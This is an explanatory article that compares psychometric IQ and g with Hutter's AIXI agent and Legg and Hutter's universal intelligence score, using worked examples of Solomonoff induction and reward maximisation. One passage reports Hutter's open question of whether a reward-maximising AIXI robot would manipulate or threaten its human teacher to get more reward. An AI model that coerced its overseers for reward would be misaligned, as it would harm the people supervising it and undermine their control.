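# AIXI, universal intelligence and IQ: two accounts of general intelligence and how they measure minds

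## Two scientific meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different mental tasks, not just one. Psychologists and theoretical computer scientists have both tried to measure it with a number. Psychologists began in the early twentieth century and developed the IQ score and g, a general factor that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The computer science approach dates from 2000, when the physicist and computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward in a world it does not know beforehand. He and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, then derived a score called universal intelligence, which in principle applies to any person, animal or machine.

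Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and evaluates mental tests, studies how people differ in mental ability and what those differences predict, such as school grades or job performance. The Institute of Medicine's *Overview of Psychological Testing* (2015) makes variability in behaviour central to its definition of the field. Psychometricians have worked without an agreed definition of intelligence. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), a report for the American Psychological Association, notes that two dozen prominent theorists gave two dozen somewhat different definitions in 1986. Neisser and colleagues were not dismayed by this, since research rarely begins with settled definitions.

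Hutter's theory begins with the question of what the best possible agent would do in an unknown world. This question makes sense even if no such agent exists and nobody has taken a test. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) expects any model of human intelligence to be messy. He studies ideal rational behaviour instead because he thinks mathematics can describe it completely, and he leaves open whether mathematics will ever do the same for consciousness. A premise of his theory is that ideal rationality captures the essence of intelligence, and he argues for it without measuring anything.

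The theory borrows some words from psychology. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and summarises what they have in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then formalises this sentence piece by piece, without using any test results.

### From school tests to AIXI

Francis Galton, who pioneered the study of individual differences in Victorian England, thought that intelligence depended on sharp senses, according to Minton's (1998) introduction to Binet and Simon's work. The English psychologist Charles Spearman tried to settle the question with statistics. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) complained that experimental psychologists carefully timed button presses but then relied on introspection to connect the results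 with real life. He proposed a "Correlational Psychology" in which researchers would compare how the same pupils ranked in Classics, in mathematics and at telling apart two nearly identical tones, and work out from the correlations what the activities share.

In Paris, Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon had a more practical aim, which was to identify children who were intellectually behind. They distrusted both the parents, who had reasons to misreport, and the doctors who listened to them. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes a series of short tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a small block of wood by sight. The whole examination lasted at most twenty minutes and involved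 no reading or writing, because Binet wanted to separate natural intelligence from schooling.

Binet thought his scale ranked children but did not, strictly speaking, measure their intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid end to end as lengths can. For practical purposes, he accepted the ranking as a measure.

The mathematical line starts in 1964, when Ray Solomonoff published a way to give simple hypotheses more initial weight than complex ones. Solomonoff had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence began as a field. Andrey Kolmogorov's measure of complexity followed in 1965. Hutter combined these ideas with decision theory in 2000 and gave a full account in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He and Legg published their paper on universal intelligence in 2007. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) made the subject accessible to late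 undergraduates in the 500-page *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers two decades of later progress and practical approximations. As proponents of AIXI, they call it the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour.

### The agent, the environment and the Two Coins Game

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The game then repeats.

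The player is the agent, the guess is its action, and the observation is how the coins land. The reward is one dollar or zero. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half of the time, and two heads and no heads each come up a quarter of the time. A player who always guesses 1 therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, twice as much as a player who always guesses 0 or always guesses 2. If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability *p*, two heads are more likely than one when *p* exceeds two thirds, and a good player who notices the bias will switch to guessing 2.

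In the general case, the agent and the environment take turns, building up a history that repeats the sequence of observation, reward and action. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history so far. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward in the same way. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works internally, so π may stand for a computer program or a person pressing buttons. Unlike the coins, which are unaffected by the player's guesses, many environments change in response to the agent's actions. In those environments, the agent has to consider an action's later effects as well as its immediate reward.

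The reward replaces the instructions used in a human test. Nobody can explain a task to a dog, so a trainer rewards the right behaviour with treats, and Legg and Hutter wanted a method that makes equally few assumptions about a machine. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that an agent that scores badly may have failed to solve the problem or failed to find out what the problem was.

### Priors, programs and Kolmogorov complexity

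To decide how to act, a player who does not know whether the coins are fair can use Bayesian updating to revise their beliefs after each result. Suppose the player's starting probabilities, called the prior, are 90 per cent that the coins are fair and 10 per cent that each lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Two heads come up with probability 0.25 if the coins are fair and 0.64 if they are biased. After seeing two heads, the player multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of two heads under that hypothesis, then rescales the two products so that they add up to 1. The probability that the coins are biased rises from 10 to 22 per cent. A second pair of heads raises it to 42 per cent and a third to 65 per cent.

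The player can average the forecasts of both hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability, rather than settle on one before guessing. With these numbers, "one head" is still very slightly the better guess after two pairs of heads in a row, and "two heads" becomes the better guess after the third. This kind of average is called a Bayesian mixture, and AIXI relies on a very large one.

An agent in a wholly unknown world faces infinitely many hypotheses, and no prior can give them all the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values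 of *k*, and its fifth value is 58. Both answers fit the data, but the test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

To use the razor in a formula, Hutter needed a definition of "simple", and he took Kolmogorov's. It rests on the idea of a universal computer, a machine that can run any program and so can imitate every other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer, the reference machine, produce that object:

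*K*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*

A program that prints a string of a trillion zeros needs only an instruction to print a zero, a loop and the number one trillion, which takes about 40 bits to write down. The string's complexity is therefore tiny compared with its length. A string of a trillion random coin flips almost certainly has no such short program, so any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n* bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

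The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on a string's complexity. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first reads a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that translator, whatever the string. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but it can exceed the complexity of a very simple object.

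Environments also have a complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that states their probabilities. The Two Coins Game has low complexity because its rules and odds fit into a few lines of code, although a long record of its tosses would have high complexity. The universal prior gives an environment of complexity *K* a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter credits the principle behind this to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every explanation that fits the facts, and Ockham, who taught that one should favour the simple ones. Solomonoff's prior keeps them all and weights them by simplicity. However, no program can compute *K* for every object, so it can only be approximated.

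### What an IQ score is

Psychologists have no list of all possible tasks, so they work with a sample. They give each person a test battery, a set of short tests that yields separate scores and an overall one. The modern Stanford-Binet, a descendant of Binet's scale, covers fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory.

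A raw total, say 70 points, has no meaning by itself. The test's makers first give the battery to a norm group, a large sample of the population with whom they want to compare later test-takers; for children, this means children of the same age. From the norm group's results they calculate the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. A person's *z* is the number of standard deviations by which he or she lies above or below the mean, and the usual conversion is

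IQ = 100 + 15*z*

If the norm group averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a raw score of 70 gives *z* = 2 and an IQ of 130. About 95 per cent of the population has an IQ between 70 and 130, according to Neisser and colleagues. Had the norm group averaged 60 points with the same spread, the same 70 points would have meant an IQ of 115. A driving test, by contrast, compares the candidate with a fixed standard, and in principle everybody can pass.

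IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", after an older calculation that divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists no longer use this calculation, which never made sense for adults, but they kept the name.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how strongly people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is calculated by multiplying each person's *z* on the first test by their *z* on the second, then averaging the products. People who are above average on both tests, or below average on both, raise *r*. If *r* is 0, a score on one test doesn't help predict the other with a straight line, and if *r* is 1 or −1, it predicts the other exactly.

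Spearman found a correlation of 0.83 between his pupils' standing in Classics and in French, and one of 0.45 between mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of scores that a linear prediction from the other accounts for, which is about 69 per cent for Classics and French and about 20 per cent for mathematics and pitch. A correlation depends only on relative positions, so if every pupil had gained ten marks in French, the 0.83 would not have changed.

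Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. The Institute of Medicine lists four ways to check it: give the same test twice, have independent judges score it, compare different versions of it, or see whether its items give consistent results. In the theory behind these checks, an observed score is a true score plus some error. One can estimate the typical size of the error from the reliability. On an IQ test with a reliability of 0.96, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3 points, so a measured IQ of 110 is compatible with a true score from about 104 to 116.

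A reliable test may not measure what people think it measures. A tape measure gives nearly the same figure for a person's head every time, but that figure is a poor guide to how well the person reasons. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The same IQ score may therefore be a valid basis for predicting school grades and a bad one for some other purpose. Neisser and colleagues note that even critics of IQ tests accept that the scores are stable and predict school achievement rather well. The critics dispute whether the scores cover enough of mental ability to be called intelligence. One of their examples is Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker's 1986 study of betting on harness races. The most skilled bettors reasoned with a model of as many as seven interacting variables, but bettors' performance was not correlated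 with their IQ.

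## How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal prior to forecast how a sequence will continue. It then uses those predictions to choose actions by sequential decision theory, which finds the best action when each action can affect what happens later. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the two theories as otherwise unconnected.

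### Solomonoff induction

In a simple prediction problem, a source produces bits one at a time by an unknown rule. The rule may determine every bit, such as "print the binary digits of π", or it may involve chance, such as "toss a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time". A predictor takes the bits so far and outputs the probability that the next one is a 1.

Solomonoff's prior for such sequences comes from an imaginary experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose each bit of a program and runs the program on the reference machine. The prior probability of a string *x*, written *M*(*x*), is the probability that the output begins with *x*. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

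*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The theory uses machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs from exceeding 1. Legg's doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), illustrates the weights with a 28-character C program that prints 1s for ever. A program for the digits of π would need at least ten times as many characters. At eight bits a character, random coin tosses would produce the first program at least 2²⁰¹⁶ times as often as the second.

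To predict the next bit, the predictor divides *M*(*x*1), the prior probability of the data followed by a 1, by *M*(*x*). In effect, every program that fits the data so far counts towards the prediction with weight 2^(−length), and the others don't count at all. Suppose that only three programs fit the data 0101. One has 10 bits and continues with 0, and the other two have 12 and 13 bits and continue with 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or about 73 per cent. If a 1 appears instead, the 10-bit program drops out and the other two keep their ratio of 2 to 1. (In the real calculation there are infinitely many programs, and no computer can complete it.)

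The prior also has a second form, which is a mixture of sources instead of a collection of individual programs:

ξ(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(ν)) × ν(*x*) over all sources ν

Here ν(*x*) is the probability that source ν produces a sequence beginning with *x*. A source that involves chance usually loses weight gradually, since it gives some probability to many different strings. The fair coins in the Two Coins Game lost weight this way after each pair of heads. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two forms of the prior agree up to a constant factor, so theorists use whichever is more convenient.

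### A limit on the total error

The natural yardstick for this predictor is an ideal one that knows the true source, μ. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities the two predictors give to the next bit, square it, and average over the sequences that the source might have produced. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the source is computable, these expected squared errors, added up over the whole infinite sequence, come to no more than

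*K*(μ) × ln 2 / 2

For a source with a complexity of 10 bits, the limit is about 3.5. Each further bit of complexity raises it by about 0.35.

An infinite series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero. If the two predicted probabilities differ by 0.1, for example, the squared error is 0.01. With a 10-bit source, the expected squared error can be 0.01 or more at no more than 346 steps, because 347 such steps would exceed the limit on the total. After the last of these steps, the expected squared error stays below 0.01.

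The theorem doesn't determine when the bad steps come. For example, a source that prints a million 0s and then switches to 1s has a short program, but the predictor will be almost certain of another 0 when the first 1 arrives. The limit also depends on the reference machine. If changing the machine adds 1,000 bits to the source's complexity, the limit rises by about 347.

Legg picks out the step in the proof that does most of the work. The true source μ is one of the sources in the mixture, where it has weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), and the other terms can only add to the total. For every string *x*, therefore,

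ξ(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × μ(*x*)

This means that the true source never gives the data more than 2^*K*(μ) times the probability the mixture does. For any predictor of this type, the total expected squared error is at most half the expected natural logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. Since the ratio is at most 2^*K*(μ), its logarithm is at most *K*(μ) × ln 2, and half of that is Solomonoff's limit.

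Bayesian methods are often criticised because someone has to choose the prior. Even equal weights depend on how one lists the possibilities. Legg describes a coin that may be fair, biased towards heads or biased towards tails. Equal weights give "fair" a probability of one third, but this rises to one half if one lists the possibilities as just "fair" and "biased". Weights based on program length are less sensitive to such choices. If a simple rule translates one description into another, a short program can carry it out, so switching descriptions changes each weight by at most a modest factor.

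*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also defends the prior. It compares an arbitrary predictor with a version of Solomonoff induction that has an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. The rival predictor's advantage is at most the amount of information about the data that it contained from the start. An expert on tides will therefore beat the universal predictor on tide tables at first. The result does not show that the world's regularities have short programs on any particular reference machine.

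### From predictions to actions

A predictor can recover from a wrong forecast because the forecast doesn't change the sequence. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss when the chance of rain is above 12.5 per cent. Carrying it doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so one can make the best choice for each day separately.

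A chess player who considered only the immediate gain from each move would take every undefended piece and walk into traps. When actions have later effects, the agent has to compare whole courses of events. If it knew the environment's probabilities, μ, it could in principle list every possible future, weight each one by its probability, and pick the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers this problem trivial because it assumes complete knowledge.

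Hutter replaced μ in this well-informed agent with the mixture ξ, extended so that the probabilities can depend on the agent's actions. Solomonoff had made the same replacement for prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, in the mixture environment.

### The AIXI equation

In his 2012 overview, Hutter writes out the simplest version in full. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

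aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each sum or maximum show what it ranges over. *U* is the reference machine, *q* is a program that acts as the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each cycle consists of an action *a*, an observation *o* and a reward *r*, in that order. The agent's last cycle is *m*.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The first *k* − 1 cycles of this record have already happened, and the rest are one imagined future. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating programs that get any part of the past wrong. Each program *q* in the sum contributes a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), and the total measures how plausible the imagined future is.

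The round brackets contain the sum of the rewards in the same imagined future, from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The equation multiplies this sum by the plausibility.

The calculation then works backwards through the maxima and sums on the left, starting from the last cycle, *m*. For each possible action in that cycle, it adds up the weighted rewards over everything the environment might do next, and keeps the action with the largest total. It repeats this for cycle *m* − 1, assuming the agent will make the best choice in cycle *m*, and continues back to the present. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

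The sums and maxima alternate because the agent chooses each action after it receives the results of the earlier ones. A chess program searches in a similar way, alternating between its own best move and its opponent's best reply. AIXI does not assume that the environment is hostile, so it averages over the environment's possible replies.

Every *q* in the equation is a deterministic program, but the equation still covers games of chance, because a random environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing them all by their total would turn them into probabilities without changing which action ranks highest.

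### A life of two cycles

In a small example, an agent lives for two cycles and can go left or right in each. It considers only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13.

| Environment | Length | Pays a reward of 1 for | Probability at the start | Probability after left has paid 1 |
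|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | left in both cycles | 8/13 | 8/9 |
| B | 3 bits | right in both cycles | 4/13 | 0 |
| C | 5 bits | left in cycle 1, right in cycle 2 | 1/13 | 1/9 |

If the agent starts by going left, it is rewarded in A and C, so the expected reward in the first cycle is 9/13. If the reward arrives, only A and C remain, and left is the better second move because A is eight times as probable as C. If it doesn't arrive, the agent must be in B, and going right will certainly bring a reward. The agent therefore gets a reward in the second cycle if it is in A or B, which adds 8/13 + 4/13 = 12/13. The total value of starting left is 21/13, or about 1.6.

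If the agent starts by going right, it gets a reward only in B, which contributes 4/13 to the expected total. After a reward, it knows that it is in B and goes right again, which adds another 4/13. After no reward, it is in A or C and goes left, which brings a reward in A and adds 8/13. The expected total is 16/13, or about 1.2. This is less than the expected total for starting left, so AIXI goes left.

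After AIXI goes left and gets a reward, the probabilities of A and C rise to 8/9 and 1/9. Their ratio is still 8 to 1 because both environments fit the reward equally well, so only the lengths of their programs affect it. AIXI goes left again, with an expected reward of 8/9, though it gets nothing if it is in C.

The example also shows the benefit of alternating sums and maxima. An agent that had to fix both moves in advance could do no better than left followed by left, which has a value of 17/13. AIXI gains 4/13 more because it can switch to right if the first move gives no reward.

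### Exploration without a bonus

This agent would have learned whether it was in B from either first move, so it had no reason to choose one for the information. In a different example, where exploration can matter, one lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The other always gives 1 in environment D and 0 in environment E, and the two environments have programs of the same length. With only one cycle left, the agent should pull the first lever, because the expected reward from the second is only 0.5.

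With two cycles left, the agent should try the uncertain lever first. This gives an average reward of 0.5 in the first cycle and reveals the environment. In the second cycle, the agent stays with this lever if it gave a reward and switches to the safe one if it didn't, which gives an average of 0.8. The expected total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pulling the safe lever twice.

Many learning algorithms need an extra reward for novelty to make them explore. AIXI explores without one because its calculation of an action's value already includes what it could do later with the information gained. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, adds that AIXI explores only where it expects to benefit and stops once it is certain enough. An agent rewarded for novelty could keep earning that reward forever by watching random static on a screen, but AIXI has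 no reason to watch unless its rewards depend on the static.

Whether AIXI explores enough depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that under some universal priors, AIXI never comes to act optimally.

### How far ahead to look

In the lever example, the best choice changed when the agent's life grew from one cycle to two. The length of life that an agent plans for is its horizon, which somebody has to set in the equation. Legg compares two agents to show how much the horizon can matter. One immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle. The other experiments for 90 cycles, earning an average of 0.1, and then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000.

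Letting the agent live forever and adding up its rewards doesn't work either, because both of these totals would then be infinite. A common solution is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time, so that the total stays finite. Under geometric discounting, a reward in cycle *i* is multiplied by α^*i*, where α is between 0 and 1. Legg calculates that his second agent has the higher total when α exceeds about 0.991. To add discounting to the AIXI equation, one multiplies each reward by its factor and lets *m* grow without limit.

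Hutter warns in his slides that "immortal agents are lazy". If a reward loses no value when delayed and there is no last cycle, an agent can keep putting off collecting it by one more cycle without its prospects ever looking worse. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, but someone still has to decide how much less. Genewein and colleagues accept that the trade-off between early and late rewards has no unique solution for tasks without a fixed end.

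### What Hutter claims for the theory

Hutter first presented AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he gave what he considered strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (2016), he went further and said that the theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions".

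The claim rests on a distinction Hutter drew in 2003. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, because a machine could search every possible game. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the machine should solve. He offers AIXI as that statement. It defines the best action for an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings except that they are computable. Finding that action, or something close to it, then becomes a problem of computation.

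In 2012 Hutter described the theory as complete because it leaves nothing for the user to specify, whereas ordinary Bayesian statistics leaves the prior open. But he put "solution" in quotation marks and called AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine.

Hutter says that one has to fix a reference machine, a lifetime and a set of possible actions and perceptions before the equation determines what AIXI does. "Nearly parameter-free", the description in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is therefore more accurate than "complete". Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's behaviour is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.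 Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

### What the theory leaves open

AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, and the theory doesn't specify what should be rewarded. Hutter assumed in 2003 that people would supply the rewards and so decide what counts as good. The equation treats a reward that the agent has extorted the same as one that it has earned. Hutter's list of open questions about an AIXI robot living among people includes whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends the theory beyond rewards to more general utility functions, which can express other goals, but someone still has to choose the utility function.

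The theory contains no list of mental abilities like the one behind an IQ test battery. The equation includes planning explicitly, in its alternating sums and maxima, and AIXI's memory is perfect because the equation uses the complete history. Logical reasoning doesn't appear in the equation, but Hutter expects both it and creativity to emerge when they help AIXI collect rewards. He concedes that most such claims are still unproven. AIXI would also start with essentially no knowledge of our world, and Hutter thinks a robot controlled by it would run out of battery unless a teacher guided it at first.

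Hutter asks whether AIXI is self-aware, in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, and leaves the question unanswered. Genewein and colleagues describe an obstacle to such a model. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so none of the worlds it considers can contain an exact copy of AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts in, or accurately model a second AIXI it might meet there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents a framework for agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like them.

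## How Legg and Hutter turned AIXI into a score for any agent

AIXI assumes it could be in any computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. The same expected reward can be used to score other agents, from a program that acts at random to a human being. Legg and Hutter wanted to call this score intelligence, so they first had to connect it with what psychologists mean by the word.

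### What the psychologists' definitions share

Legg and Hutter's article starts with ten definitions of intelligence. Binet equated it with judgement, in which he included adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests later overtook the Stanford-Binet, described it as the ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Robert Sternberg defines it as the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own society, whether that means good grades or a career in basketball.

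*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter find that three features recur. Intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment. It involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. Together these give the informal definition, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't mention learning, but an agent that faces many environments can't know them all beforehand, so it has to learn.

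A statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published with 52 signatories describes intelligence as a very general mental capability and names some of its parts, such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities like these. A person who lacked one of them would do badly in some environments, so their informal definition covers these capacities without listing them. It also allows for a machine that succeeds through capacities no human has.

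Other definitions were harder to fit in. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for Americans, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and Legg and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person already has, so they ask whether a library is intelligent. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" raises the question of whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, while solving it eventually may only take trying every possibility, so they regard intelligence as adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

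Legg and Hutter grouped the ten definitions because they express similar views, but their larger collection includes several that differ. M. E. Haggerty's, for example, lists eight faculties from sensation to reasoning and doesn't mention a goal or an environment. The informal definition therefore summarises one large group of definitions, and someone who started from another group could have reached a different formula.

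### From the informal definition to the formula

The formula has a symbol for each part of the informal definition, and one factor that corresponds to nothing in it.

| Informal definition | In the formula |
|---|---|
| an agent | π, a rule for choosing actions |
| ability to achieve | V(π, μ), the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| goals | the rewards, which are part of each environment μ |
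| a wide range of environments | the sum over E, a set of computable environments |
| (nothing) | 2^(−K(μ)), a weight that halves with each bit of the environment's complexity |

The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ{μ in E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Calculating the score means working out the agent's expected total reward in every environment in E, multiplying each total by that environment's weight and adding up the results. Nobody can do this exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

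The set E contains only computable environments. Most possible rules for assigning probabilities to observations and rewards have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test. The environments can still involve chance, since only the probabilities have to be computable. Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real universe may not be computable by arguing that no known law of physics, including those of quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense. Even if one were, they expect a computable approximation to remain accurate in a huge range of situations.

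### Why the total reward can't exceed 1

An agent that lives forever could collect infinite reward. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but this also limits how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, it plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever the limit, some tasks need more. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

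The discount factor can also determine which agent scores higher, as in Legg's comparison of an agent that collected rewards immediately with one that experimented first. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, not one for each discount factor. They therefore restricted E to environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1. The total is then always finite, and the timing of rewards becomes part of the environment. Since E includes environments that give rewards early and others that give them late, it covers every way of valuing time.

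The Two Coins Game doesn't qualify because it pays a dollar for each correct guess forever. It would have to offer shrinking prizes, such as a half, a quarter and an eighth of a dollar, or stop paying after a fixed total.

### Why simple environments count most

The weights are the same as in the universal prior. Legg and Hutter justify them by arguing that an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should consider the simpler ones more likely, by Occam's razor, and that an intelligence measure should reward agents for applying this principle well.

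Good choices don't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After twelve rounds any sensible player will have settled on yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. The measure therefore has to reward good choices on average, even if they sometimes end badly. The weights help because a program for the game with the shooting needs an extra instruction for round thirteen, so it counts for less than a program for the same game without it.

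Legg and Hutter distinguish complex environments from difficult ones, a distinction that Gottfredson's description of general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity may obscure. An environment with elaborate rules is complex but very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They call a problem difficult if even the simplest good solution is complex. The weights depend on the environment's complexity because Occam's razor is about which environment the agent is likely to be in, and a likely environment can be easy or hard. In his thesis, Legg describes this as a choice. He thinks weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution instead "may have some merit", and notes that a similar principle can work well in practice for combining the forecasts of several experts.

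Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A single 100-bit environment adds less than one part in 10³⁰ to the score.

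### The playground slide

One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting in cycle *k* brings a reward of 2^(−*k*−4), and climbing brings nothing. In the cycle after climbing, the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle *k* brings a reward of 2^(−*k*). If the first reward comes in cycle 1, the two obvious strategies earn the following.

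| Strategy | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Total over all cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Climb and slide in turn | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

An agent that looks only at the next reward prefers 1/32 to nothing, so it stays at the bottom. An agent that looks two cycles ahead compares 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64 with 1/4 and climbs, which gives it a total more than five times as high.

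The rewards shrink over time to keep their total below 1, so an agent that starts climbing late earns much less. An agent that rests once before climbing earns 1/32 + 1/6, or about 0.2, compared with 0.33 for one that climbs from the start. An agent that always tosses a coin to choose between resting and climbing earns 9/40 on average, over three times as much as one that always rests.

### Ranking simple agents

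Legg and Hutter check the formula by asking whether it ranks simple agents sensibly. They rank an agent that acts at random below all others except those that try to fail, because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

The next agent up is a basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the highest estimated next reward 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Legg and Hutter argue that it beats the random agent in almost all environments. The slide is an exception if the learner settles on resting, because choosing at random earns more reward there.

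The basic learner can't learn to do well in an environment that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between up and down, but the learner's table doesn't record the previous action. A learner whose table covers the last two cycles can discover the rule, so it ranks higher. A learner that also adds up its estimates of the next two rewards ranks higher still, because this is enough to make it climb the slide.

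These comparisons are plausibility arguments. Legg and Hutter don't calculate Υ for any of the agents, and they don't prove that the environments where a more capable learner does better outweigh those where it does worse. They say it is usually hard to tell which of several more complex agents scores higher.

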